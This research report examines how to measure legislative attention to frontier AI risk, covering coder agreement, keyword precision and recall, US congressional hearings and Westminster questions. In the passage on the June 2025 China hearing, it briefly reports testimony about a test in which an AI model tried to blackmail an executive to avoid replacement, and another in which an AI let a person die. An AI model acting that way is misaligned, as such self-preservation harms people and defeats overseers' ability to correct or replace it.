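Raw agreement between two coders is misleading when a subject is rare. Suppose they each flag 20 of 1,000 speeches, but only five speeches are flagged by both. They agree on 97% of the speeches because both left nearly all of them unflagged. Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for agreement that would arise by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and in this example it is 0.23. Krippendorff's alpha (α) is similar and can handle more than two coders.

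Two studies outside legislatures help show what to expect. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to identify the AI risks that 200 large companies acknowledge in their public documents. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people judged whether news sentences presented AI as a danger, a benefit or neither.

| Study | Judgement | Person and person | Person and model |
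|---|---|---|---|
| Chueri and Törnberg | Does the speech concern AI and work? | not given | κ 0.947, or 0.679 on hard cases |
| Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues | Which of 22 categories fits the speech? | α 0.59–0.68 | α 0.60–0.64 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Does the passage acknowledge an AI risk? | κ 0.43–0.72 | κ 0.64–0.88 |
| *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* | Does the sentence present AI as a danger? | κ 0.675 before ChatGPT, 0.637 after | no model used |

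People often disagree about what a text is about, so a fair test of a model is whether it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. A perfect match with one person would be suspicious. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of conversations with an AI agent, a model qualified for each judgement only if its agreement with the human labels came within 0.05 of the agreement between the two human coders. This rule was set before any scores were examined.

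Human coders also miss things. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) had a person and a model list the political actors mentioned in speeches, and in Hungary the model found about 39% more references per speech than the person. The study pooled both lists, removed anything that was not in the speech, and scored both coders against the result. For frontier AI risk, where one indirect sentence can determine how a speech is coded, pooling would probably give a better standard than a single reader.

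### No validated scheme for frontier AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a dictionary or coding scheme for frontier AI risk and tested it on legislative records. This may be partly because researchers disagree on the categories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews schemes that divide catastrophic risk into two, three or four types in different ways, and calls the choices "fairly subjective".

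Saeri and colleagues used the closest available scheme for separating frontier AI risk from other talk about AI. It has 24 categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from earlier frameworks. Three categories cover most of frontier AI risk: cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; AI that pursues its own goals against human ones; and AI with dangerous capabilities. The researchers searched for 165 terms, extracted the surrounding text, had GPT-5.2 label each passage, and reviewed the labels for every company by hand.

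Adapting the scheme to parliaments would take some care. It puts the term "human control" in a fourth category, on loss of human agency, next to "right to explanation" and "automated decision-making". A member's call for a person to review benefit decisions would be coded there, and so might a warning that AI could escape human control. The scheme also leaves out passages that report an outsider's position, such as a shareholder proposal. A member who reads out a scientist's warning has spent time on the risk, so a parliamentary version would have to drop that rule.

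The agreement figures don't guarantee that the labels for these three categories are reliable either. The κ of 0.64–0.88 measures agreement on whether a passage acknowledges any AI risk. For the specific risks, the researchers measured the overlap between two coders' labels on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.51–0.76 between the model and a person and 0.48–0.64 between two people. Almost no company in the study acknowledged dangerous capabilities, so the 500 test passages probably contained few examples of that risk.

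Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, applied the same repository to news from six countries, using its seven broad headings instead of the 24 categories. Against 300 items that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o had an average F1 score of 0.90 and a perfect 1.00 for the heading on AI system safety, failures and limitations. That heading covers both chatbots with weak guardrails and AI that wipes out humanity. In the American sample, left-leaning outlets wrote about the chatbots and right-leaning outlets about the threat to humanity. The heading on misuse is just as mixed, with complaints that the government wanted to "make AI woke" alongside a few stories about biological weapons. Counting mentions of frontier AI risk therefore requires narrower headings, even if a model can apply the broad ones accurately.

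Other schemes measure different things. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* describes the AGORA project, which codes the risks and harms that appear in enacted laws. *What Washington Says About AGI* uses language models to score individual members of Congress.

### Correcting the count

Most people who study legislatures care more about totals and proportions than about any single speech. In *Sentiment and position-taking analysis of parliamentary debates*, Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro (2020) reviewed 61 studies and noted this difference between social scientists and computer scientists, who more often want the right label for each text. A researcher who wants totals can tolerate many errors, as long as their size is known.

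Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and recall is the share of texts belonging to the category that the coder flagged. They are easy to confuse. Rudra and colleagues also trained a program to recognise questions in hearings, and report that it got 291 of 379 right, or 77%. Their text describes the 379 as real questions, which would make 77% the recall, but a caption describes them as utterances that the program labelled as questions, which would make it the precision.

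If *F* is the number of flagged texts, *P* the precision and *R* the recall, the flagged texts include *F* × *P* true ones. Those make up a fraction *R* of all the true texts, so the true number *N* is

$$N = \frac{F \times P}{R}$$

Suppose a dictionary flags 400 speeches in a year, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5. Of the flagged speeches, 240 are about frontier AI risk. These are half of all the speeches on the topic, so the true number is 480. The raw count of 400 is too low even though 160 of the flagged speeches are false positives.

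Precision is easy to estimate by reading a random sample of the flagged speeches, but recall is much harder. If those 480 speeches are part of an archive of 100,000, the 240 missed ones are scattered among 99,600 unflagged speeches. A researcher who read 1,000 of these at random would expect to find two or three, and would have to read more than 20,000 to find 50.

The usual solution is to sample from a smaller pool. If 2,000 speeches mention AI in some form and include all those about frontier AI risk, the 240 missed speeches are among 1,600 of them, and reading about 330 of those 1,600 should turn up 50. But this assumes that every speech about frontier AI risk uses one of the AI terms, and the estimate leaves out any that don't.

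Chueri and Törnberg report 95.7% recall for the language model, but only on the speeches that their dictionaries had selected. They report no recall figure for the dictionaries. If the dictionaries found 70% of the speeches on AI and work, the whole procedure would have found only about 67% (0.7 × 0.957).

A small sample also leaves the corrected number uncertain. If the researcher estimates a recall of 0.5 from 50 true speeches, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. The corrected total could be from 375 to 665, before allowing for any error in the precision estimate.

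### When members change their vocabulary

The correction works for a trend only if precision and recall stay the same or the researcher measures them again. Suppose the dictionary includes "superintelligence" and "loss of control", and over a few years members adopt these terms in place of phrases such as "machines we can't switch off", raising recall from 0.5 to 0.8. The true number of speeches is still 480, but the dictionary now catches 384 of them. At a precision of 0.6, the raw count rises 60%, from 400 to 640, although attention has not changed.

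Correcting with the old recall of 0.5 would give 768 true speeches, which is also 60% too many. The correct count, using the new recall of 0.8, is 480.

Precision can drift too. If child protection campaigners start calling their cause "AI safety", precision might fall from 0.6 to 0.4. With recall at 0.5 and 480 true speeches, the dictionary would then flag 600 speeches, again with no change in attention. Drift can also hide growth, as the spread of the abbreviation "AI" probably does in the AI Index.

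Members' staff may be speeding up such changes by writing with AI. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker searched the entire Congressional Record for AI-written text and found that members and their staff had widely adopted the tools. Language models tend to favour standard terms, so a staffer who drafts a speech with one may write "frontier AI" where the member would have used a looser term. Decker did not test this effect, but it would raise a dictionary's recall even if no one in Congress had become more worried.

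A keyword list can also create a false trend. A list built from transcripts of 2025 and 2026 will match recent speeches more easily than older ones, so it will show a rise even if there was none. Irani and colleagues drew their extra keywords from the 18 years of hearings they studied, so those words probably work best for the periods with the most discussion.

The remedy is to draw a separate sample for each year, have people code it, and recalculate precision and recall. With 50 speeches a year that are truly about frontier AI risk, a jump in recall from 0.5 to 0.8 would be clear because the margins of error, 0.36–0.64 and 0.69–0.91, do not overlap. A change from 0.5 to 0.6 would be too small to distinguish from sampling error, but it would raise the raw count by 20%.

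## Hearings and committee reports in the US Congress

Because there is no tested scheme for frontier AI risk, existing counts for the US Congress cover AI in general. Most concern committee hearings, of which Congress holds hundreds a year. Researchers can measure these hearings in several ways.

### What a hearing offers to count

The simplest measure is the number of hearings on AI. It is a fair guide to committee effort, but it gives a hearing with one official the same weight as one with a panel of eight.

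Counting witnesses gives more weight to hearings with larger panels. The record also names each witness's employer, so researchers can work out which kinds of people committees invite. Members get much of their information on technical subjects from witnesses. The chair picks most of the witnesses, so the list is evidence of whom the chair wanted members to hear.

Word counts come closest to measuring the share of a hearing's time spent on frontier AI risk. House members normally get five minutes each for questions, so the length of a hearing depends heavily on how many attend, and the share of words on the topic is more useful than the raw number. Transcripts can also lack part of what the committee received, because witnesses read out a short statement and submit a longer one in writing, and members who run out of time can ask for written answers.

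The most detailed unit of analysis is the exchange, a member's question and the witness's answer. It lets a researcher see whether a member asked about loss of control or a witness raised it in reply to a question about something else.

None of these units covers informal meetings, such as the roundtable on AI that Rep. Min's office described.

### Witnesses at AI hearings, 2017 to 2025

For its 2026 index, Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The 2023 jump followed the public release of generative AI tools in late 2022. At a June 2023 hearing of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, whose transcript is titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the chair mentioned ChatGPT in the opening statement and said the committee expected to hold several hearings on AI during that Congress.

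The hearings dataset C-QUERI, by Rudra and colleagues, records 69,149 witnesses at 16,130 hearings, or about 4.3 per hearing. At that rate, the 102 witnesses in 2025 would mean about 24 hearings on AI, and the five witnesses in 2017 may all have appeared at one. The dataset covers a little over 19 years, so it averages more than 800 hearings a year. If Congress held about as many in 2025, roughly 3% of them were on AI, which is a small share but a large rise from almost none in 2017.

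Stanford HAI's policy chapter does not explain what made a hearing AI-related, and the choice of rule could greatly change the totals. For state laws, Stanford HAI required the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the text. If it looked for that phrase in hearing titles, it would have missed a June 2025 hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". If it searched whole transcripts, it would have included hearings on farming or veterans in which one member mentioned AI, and the 2025 total would probably be far above 102. The totals suggest a fairly narrow rule.

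The witness series is also new. The 2025 edition of the index has no similar series, so there is no earlier version to compare it with, as there was when the British mention count fell by more than half.

Stanford HAI also sorted the witnesses by sector:

| Congress | Industry | Government | Academia | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 13% | 35% | 26% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 19% | 17% | 35% | 30% |
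| 117th (2021–22) | 28% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 27% | 15% | 25% | 33% |
| 119th (2025 only) | 37% | 10% | 15% | 38% |

In the latest Congress, the "other" category of witnesses, which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, is one percentage point larger than industry, although Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group. Industry's share rose in 2025, after control of the Senate changed, and not in 2023, when the number of witnesses rose sharply. The new chairs' preferences may be part of the reason.

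The 2017–18 percentages could come from as few as 23 witnesses, with three from industry and eight from government. In 2025 alone, about 38 of the 102 witnesses (37%) came from industry and about ten (10%) from government. If the 2017–18 total was close to 23, the number of government witnesses stayed about the same, and their share fell because committees added dozens of people from companies and other organisations.

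Congress has no question time, so it matters that few witnesses at AI hearings are officials. Most of the witnesses have no power over policy, and the hearings are therefore used more often to gather opinions than to hold the government to account. The witness series would miss some accountability work, however, such as a member asking an agency head about AI at a hearing on the agency's budget.

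The sector labels are also uncertain. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing*, lists the four witnesses at a House hearing on AI regulation in May 2025. Two came from research and advocacy groups, the AI Now Institute and the R Street Institute. The others came from the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, and General Catalyst, an investment firm that may not build AI itself. Industry's share of the panel could range from none to half, depending on how a coder classifies the Chamber and General Catalyst.

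Between 2017 and 2025, general AI governance had the most witnesses of any subject, with 113, followed by national security and defence with 74. The House heard about twice as many witnesses as the Senate overall. The gap was widest on finance and economic policy, where the House heard 36 witnesses and the Senate three. On health, each chamber heard nine.

Frontier AI risk is not one of the 12 subjects. A hearing on loss of control would probably fall under general AI governance, and one on AI-assisted biological attacks under national security, alongside hearings on chip exports and military purchasing. The number of hearings under both subjects could therefore grow without any more attention to severe harm.

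### Committee reports

Stanford HAI's 2025 edition separately counts mentions of AI in committee reports. There were 136 in the 118th Congress (2023–24), up 83.8% from the previous Congress, which implies 74 in 2021–22. The 2026 edition has the witness series but no section on committee reports.

Mentions in reports less than doubled between the two Congresses, while the number of witnesses rose sevenfold between 2022 and 2023 alone. One reason may be that a chair can call a hearing on AI within weeks of becoming interested, but a committee normally issues a report only when a bill has enough support to get through it.

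The 74 mentions for 2021–22 probably include many passing remarks in reports on unrelated bills, which would raise the starting level and make the increase look smaller. The count also presumably leaves out the Senate road map on AI legislation of May 2024, one of the best-known documents on AI to come out of Congress that year, because it was not a committee report.

### Splitting hearings into questions and answers

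Rudra and colleagues built C-QUERI to study how members question witnesses. It covers 76 committees in both chambers, from the 108th Congress, which began in 2003, to the 117th. They split the transcripts into utterances and trained a program to label each one as a question or an answer.

Since no labelled hearing transcripts existed, they trained it on about 60,000 questions and as many answers from a Reddit forum where users interview a guest, plus 2,344 of each from the UK Parliament. They report 87% accuracy on a sample of 800 hearing utterances that they labelled by hand, but their counts of right and wrong labels add up to 770. If the other 30 were all errors, the accuracy would be 84%.

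They then tested whether a program could predict a member's party from the wording of a question alone. It was right 59% of the time, against 52% for always guessing the more common party. When they left speakers' names in the text, accuracy rose to 92%, presumably because the program associated the names with parties. With wording alone, the gain over the simple guess was about 11 percentage points in the Veterans' Affairs committees, but the program did worse than the simple guess in the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law.

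Researchers could use the same approach to test whether members raise loss of control of frontier AI themselves or wait for witnesses to do so, and whether the parties ask about it differently. They could also check whether company witnesses answer directly when a member asks how they would control a dangerous model. Rudra and colleagues cite an earlier study of 20 hearings that examined whether witnesses answered the questions they were asked, so this kind of analysis has been done on a small scale.

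C-QUERI can't be used this way for recent hearings, because Rudra and colleagues built it from transcripts available in April 2022, months before generative AI reached the public. They describe another dataset, CoCoHD, which extends to the 118th Congress and includes part of the surge in AI hearings. But it keeps each transcript whole, so anyone studying individual exchanges would have to split the text first.

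Updating C-QUERI would help only partly, because official transcripts can take up to two years to appear. A full download in December 2026 could still lack some hearings from early 2025 and would have almost none from autumn 2025. A chart of words spoken about AI would therefore fall at the end even if members were talking about it more. Witness counts largely avoid this problem, because witnesses' names are public as soon as the hearing takes place.

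Unofficial transcripts come out much faster than official ones. *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026), on the news site Tech Policy Press, provided the text of a House hearing the day after it took place. At the hearing, on 14 January 2026, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios testified about the government's AI plan, and Democrats attacked the administration's campaign against state AI laws.

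Hearing transcripts that are published quickly need checking. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a court reporter's transcript of a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, twice has "fret" where the witness evidently said "threat". It also has "in secure code" for "insecure code", which reverses the meaning, and attributes a witness's answer to Dusty Johnson, the member who had asked the question. A keyword search for "threat" would miss two uses, and a count by speaker would credit Johnson with the witness's words.

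Stanford HAI's series stops at 2025, so evidence for 2026 has to come from individual hearings such as the one with Kratsios. The same House committee on China also returned to the subject in a 2026 hearing, for which the Office of Rep. André Carson lists three witnesses, from the Brookings Institution, the Silverado Policy Accelerator and the America First Policy Institute. All three would fall under "other" in Stanford HAI's scheme. The two hearings are evidence that committees were still discussing AI in 2026, but they cannot establish whether the number of witnesses rose or fell.

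### Six Senate hearings, read closely

Unlike the AI Index, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies a few hearings in depth. It examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of AI company insiders. For three of the six, Leach relied on transcripts from Tech Policy Press.

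Leach began with a table of every witness's employer and the interest each one represented. The next step was to group statements into broad themes, using passages of one to six lines. Throughout the coding, Leach also wrote memos on a single question: what shared understandings of AI came up in the hearings? Three of them recurred in the testimony of industry witnesses and in the senators' own remarks:

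- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, hoped that AI would one day help with climate change and cancer, but added that current systems could not do so. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.
- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. When Blumenthal mentioned experts' calls to pause AI development, the comment was "I don't think it's going to happen".
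- **American AI serves American values.** Witnesses and senators contrasted an American approach that favours innovation with a Chinese one directed by the state.

A mention count would record Altman's statement and Blumenthal's as two mentions of AI and cancer, without showing that the qualification had disappeared. A count of remarks about a pause would include Blumenthal's as attention to the proposal, although he was dismissing it. Close reading can show the lost qualification and the dismissal, as well as which options members ruled out before debating them.

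It is harder to show that senators got these ideas from industry. Altman did speak before Blumenthal, but Booker used the genie image at the first hearing, so he cannot have taken it from Dally's testimony at the third. Leach cites Chris Coons as a senator taking up the idea of American AI, but Coons also spoke at the first hearing, before some of the industry witnesses quoted in support of the point. Senators may have picked up these ideas from the press, from earlier lobbying or from one another. Leach also reports no second coder and does not say how often each theme appeared, so readers cannot tell whether the quoted passages are typical.

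Leach writes from an openly critical position, drawing on Steven Lukes's work on how powerful groups shape what others see as their own interests, and on Langdon Winner's argument that technologies carry political choices. Leach treats claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, largely as hype that distracts from present harms such as discrimination and energy use. This position affects the study's themes. None covers severe risk, although Leach quotes Altman's fear that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and Blumenthal's view that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away. Someone looking for frontier AI risk could code the same 15 hours quite differently.

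Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but industry's share depends on which labels are counted. One passage puts industry at ten of sixteen participants, although 21 people testified. In the witness table, eight of the 21 (38%) have only a technology industry label. Adding Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach labels as both academic and industry, makes ten (48%). Adding three people from the insiders' hearing whose labels include present or former industry ties makes 13 (62%). These three testified largely because they had left AI companies, so counting them as industry voices would be misleading.

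One objection to Leach is that industry witnesses may raise severe risks themselves, as Altman did. If they do, attention to frontier AI risk could rise along with the share of industry witnesses. The June 2025 hearing on China is a useful test because a company representative testified alongside two witnesses from outside industry.

### A hearing on China that turned to superintelligence

The House committee on competition with China held the hearing on 25 June 2025. The chair, John Moolenaar, opened by comparing AI to the space race and calling for strict controls on chip exports. His statement was about the danger of China winning, which fitted the hearing's title.

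Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, also talked about Chinese AI, but he played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate an AI army that had escaped human control. He announced a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values, and said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe".

The three witnesses disagreed about how much weight to give such dangers, and their sectors are a poor guide to their views:

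- Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient. Clark warned that AI could help people make biological weapons, and described a test in which Anthropic's own model tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Clark asked for more federal capacity to test models.
- Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, described a second race, towards superintelligence, as "humanity against time". Beall asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponisation.
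- Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, worried most about moving too slowly. Asked whether too much emphasis on safety could hold the country back, Mahnken said "Absolutely".

Stanford HAI's categories would put Clark in industry and both Beall and Mahnken in "other". Clark raised severe risks at length, and the sharpest disagreement was between Beall and Mahnken. Counting witnesses by sector would therefore be a very poor measure of how much attention this hearing gave to frontier AI risk.

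Leach's concern about influence still partly applies here, because Clark steered members towards particular conclusions. When Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether the blackmail test was a reason to worry, Clark said no, because AI companies research such behaviour and publish the results. Clark also told Johnson that the company had so far seen no trade-off between safety and winning the race, and recommended that federal agencies adopt AI faster, which would benefit the company because it sells AI. An industry witness can alert members to severe risks and still encourage them to leave much of the solution to companies.

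Members' questions were more varied than the title suggests. These were the first eight to question the witnesses:

| Member | Main subjects | Frontier AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi | Chinese AI, chip exports, a test in which an AI let a person die | Yes, in part |
| Moolenaar | Chip smuggling, Cold War lessons, immigration | No |
| Carson | Information warfare | No |
| LaHood | A ban on state AI laws | No |
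| Dunn | The blackmail test, hidden behaviour in Chinese models | Yes |
| Moulton | State laws, an international agreement on extreme uses | Borderline |
| Johnson | Data centres abroad, whether safety slows progress | Borderline |
| Torres | Chip production, energy, the race to superintelligence | No |

Two of the eight members clearly asked about frontier AI risk, and a generous coder might count four. Ritchie Torres described superintelligence as a prize that would make the winner the century's superpower. A keyword dictionary would flag that remark, although it was not about danger. Moulton asked what limits countries should set on AI, and Beall brought up superintelligence in reply, so counting the exchange as Moulton's attention to the subject would be a stretch.

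Members who spoke later went further. According to Transformer, Jill Tokuda asked whether any country losing control of AI could create an independent superintelligent actor, and Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that does its own research and development. Ro Khanna brought up outside checks on safety standards. Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda are Democrats, while Dunn and Moran are Republicans, so members of both parties showed interest.

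A coder who relied on the title would classify the hearing under competition with China. Irani and colleagues sampled the first 3,000 words of other hearings. For this hearing, that sample would include Krishnamoorthi's warning but none of the questions.

Press reports are no better a substitute for the transcript. Fox Business, in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, emphasised that members of both parties wanted the United States to lead. Transformer agreed that beating China was the main theme, but spent most of its account on the safety questions and saw the hearing as a sign that Washington was taking AGI seriously.

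## Parliamentary questions and debates outside the United States

In most democracies outside the United States, a member of parliament can question a minister about AI without a committee chair's consent, but parliaments limit some kinds of question far more tightly than others.

### How parliaments ration questions

MPs at Westminster enter a draw to ask oral questions. In the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), two clerks from the Table Office, which handles MPs' questions, explained that a member who is drawn loses the slot if the government transfers the question to another department. Several departments share responsibility for AI, so a question on AI-assisted cyberattacks could belong to the ministers for technology, security or defence. MPs therefore have a reason to submit a broad question to the department clearly responsible for AI and save the pointed one for the follow-up,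 which needs no notice.

Party also affects who gets to speak. In the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, the parties take turns asking follow-up questions. When several peers stood up at once during an exchange on superintelligence in January 2026, the government's chief whip called for "the Lib Dem Bench next and then the Conservative Benches". In the Commons, the Speaker calls a Liberal Democrat spokesperson near the end of an exchange. The mix of parties in an exchange depends mostly on convention, so it is poor evidence of which party cares most.

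Written questions have looser limits, and an MP who reaches the electronic limit can submit more on paper. Peers can file six a day and 12 a week. They added the daily limit to their rulebook after a committee report of 1988–89, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026). In Canada, a member can have only four questions pending at a time, according to the Hansard Society. A member at that limit has to wait for an answer before submitting another question, so a Canadian count partly depends on how fast ministers answer.

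Clerks filter written questions too. If a question seems to break the House's rules, they query it with the member, who may redraft or withdraw it. Historically they queried 25% of questions, but the rate fell to 15% in the 2024–26 session and 6% in the current one. The rules did not change, but the clerks chose to apply them more lightly because they had so many questions to process. Some of the recent growth may therefore consist of questions that clerks would previously have queried.

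A department can also decline to answer questions on a subject, most often for reasons of national security. Clerks then stop accepting written questions to that department on the subject until the end of the session at the latest. If a department did this for some aspect of AI and national security, the count of written questions would fall even though members were still trying to ask them.

Three heavy users of written questions told the Procedure Committee in June 2026 that they value such questions partly because time for oral ones is so short, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). But oral questions let other members join in. When Baroness Berger asked the government about superintelligence in February 2026, six other peers asked follow-up questions. An oral exchange can therefore show how many other members wanted to pursue a subject and which part of it they cared about,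 whereas a written question shows only that one member's office was interested.

The submitted text of an oral question may reveal less than that of a written one. A written question has to contain the member's whole point, but a member who wins an oral slot can submit something vague and ask about extinction in the follow-up. Researchers who search only the submitted text will miss the follow-up.

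Neither House of the UK Parliament has a slot reserved for AI. In October 2026 Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the Lords would try out a regular question session on AI, given how fast the technology is moving. The reply, published by UK Parliament, was that the responsible committee had no plans for one because peers could already use topical questions and other procedures. Exchanges on AI in the Lords therefore depend on peers securing time for them.

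### Six exchanges at Westminster

Between December 2025 and May 2026, members of the two Houses discussed severe harm from AI in the following six exchanges, among others.

On 10 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second Commons debating chamber where MPs do not vote. He defined the subject as AI that could directly harm or kill people, for example through cyberattacks or by escaping human control, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record. But his speech also covered hospital scans, energy use, scams and job losses, and MPs interrupted to ask about mental health chatbots and sign language. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said the technology secretary had told the committee a week earlier that the government would legislate where necessary,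 but had not committed to an AI bill.

In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" and quoted a warning about autonomous systems from the head of MI5, the domestic security service. He called on ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and to prevent its development in the UK (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Kidron, who sits with no party, was more worried about dependence on American suppliers. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that current methods would reach human-level AI and talked about power cuts.

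On 26 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked an oral question in the House of Lords about superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, replied that experts disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it, and that the government would stay vigilant. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked why the government had still not published its consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models. Lloyd would not speculate about future legislation. The transcript is in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

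In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, peers disagreed about whether one was possible. The Bishop of Hereford supported a moratorium, Baroness Neville-Jones thought it desirable but out of reach while Donald Trump was US president, and Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. Lloyd mentioned the Council of Europe's convention on AI in reply, and Clement-Jones quoted this back to the government the following week.

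In a House of Lords oral question on 3 February 2026, Berger, a Labour peer, asked when AI superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect the country. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. Asked about regulation, he said the government would legislate "where necessary" but carefully, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript.

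At Commons oral questions on 20 May 2026, the submitted question was what the technology secretary was doing to help ensure that AI is developed responsibly. In the Westminster Brief transcript, the follow-up was a call for enforceable international standards to replace voluntary commitments, with a comparison of the existential risks of advanced AI to nuclear and biological threats. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister, said that regulations already apply where AI is used and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots.

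The table scores members' contributions to these exchanges, excluding those by ministers. It includes all the follow-up questions to the oral questions, the opening speeches in the debates (two on 10 December, eight on 8 January and five on 29 January) and the five interruptions on 10 December. The two middle columns show how many contributions contain the exact words. The last column shows how many are clearly about frontier AI risk, at least in part, with the total including borderline cases in brackets.

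| Date | Contributions | "artificial intelligence" | "superintelligence" | About frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 (4) |
| 8 January | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 (8) |
| 26 January | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 (5) |
| 29 January | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 (5) |
| 3 February | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 (4) |
| 20 May | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 (3) |
| Total | 38 | 3 | 12 | 20 (29) |

"Artificial intelligence" is nearly useless as a search term here, because almost everyone said "AI". The full phrase does not appear in the transcripts of 26 January and 3 February, so the AI Index would count those two Lords sittings only if a peer used the phrase during other business. It would count each of the other four sittings once.

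"Superintelligence" does better. Nine of the 12 contributions that contained the word were clearly about frontier AI risk (75% precision), but there were 20 such contributions in all (45% recall). Hunt's opening speech on 29 January called for an international agreement on superintelligent AI and quoted a warning about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", but it contains neither search term because Hunt said "superintelligent AI" or "ASI".

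The search did worst on 3 February, when the only follow-up question that contained "superintelligence" was about the job market. Berger and Tarassenko said "superintelligent", and Viscount Colville asked about the reports on "catastrophic risks" that California requires from developers.

Searching for any word beginning with "superintelligen" partly fixes this. It flags 18 contributions, 14 of them clearly relevant, which raises recall to 70% and precision to 78%. The six relevant contributions it misses include both of the relevant questions on 20 May, one about existential risk and the other about AI models that find weaknesses in software. Neither question used a term that would appear on a list drawn up from the Lords debates, so a researcher using such a list would underestimate the Commons' interest.

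These rates would not hold for the whole parliamentary record. Precision would probably be lower, because all six exchanges were already about AI and four were explicitly about superintelligence or loss of control. The content scores also come from a single reading, and a second coder would probably score several of the nine borderline cases differently. For example, Browning's speech on 8 January was about AI safety in general and mentioned financial and mental health risks, but Browning's concern for future generations could be read either way.

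It is also better to count members and ministers separately. Ministers repeat the terms in the question, so Lloyd used "superintelligence" several times when replying on 26 January, including to say that experts disagree about it. Ministers may also reply on a different subject. When Colville asked about reports on catastrophic risk, Leong talked about investment, AI skills and small firms.

Copies of the official record also need checking. In the Westminster Brief transcript of 26 January, the speakers' names are shifted by one place, so Lloyd's opening reply appears under Hunt's name. The last reply appears twice. A program that counted words by speaker would attribute a minister's words to Hunt and count the last reply twice.

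### Evidence to select committees

Select committees question witnesses much as US committees do. On 17 December 2025, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, heard from two American professors for its inquiry into AI regulation. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville studies AI safety, and Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School studies how AI affects work and education.

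The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) shows that both witnesses and members raised frontier AI risk. Baroness Lawrence asked whether technology companies could regulate themselves. Professors Mollick and Yampolskiy both said no. Mollick cited commercial incentives and the breadth of AI's effects, while Yampolskiy said that no company knows how to control superintelligence. Lord Murray asked about AI over the next ten years. After Yampolskiy warned against building superintelligence, Murray asked how to stop it.

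Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had been sent a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and asked the professors how worried they were on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven, and Mollick settled on five. Mollick was more sceptical than Yampolskiy that anyone would build superintelligence, and also wanted attention given to changes to jobs and education that had already begun.

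A count of hearings would record this session as one hearing, classified under human rights. A count of words would show far more attention to frontier AI risk, but much of it would come from Yampolskiy, who raised the subject in answers on other matters. The choice of witness is evidence of interest, since the committee's chair introduced Yampolskiy as the author of a book on superintelligence. Researchers who want to know what interested members should still code the questions separately, as with the US House hearing on China.

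The transcript is also provisional. Witnesses and members had 14 days to send corrections, so researchers should note which version they used.

### The surge in written questions

Written questions are the easiest of these records to search, but they have been the hardest to interpret since 2024. MPs and peers submitted 90,331 in 2025, up 84% from 49,125 in 2024, according to *Number of written questions to government departments doubles in a year*, a Sky News story republished by Radio Royal. The 2024 figure was close to the average for the previous decade.

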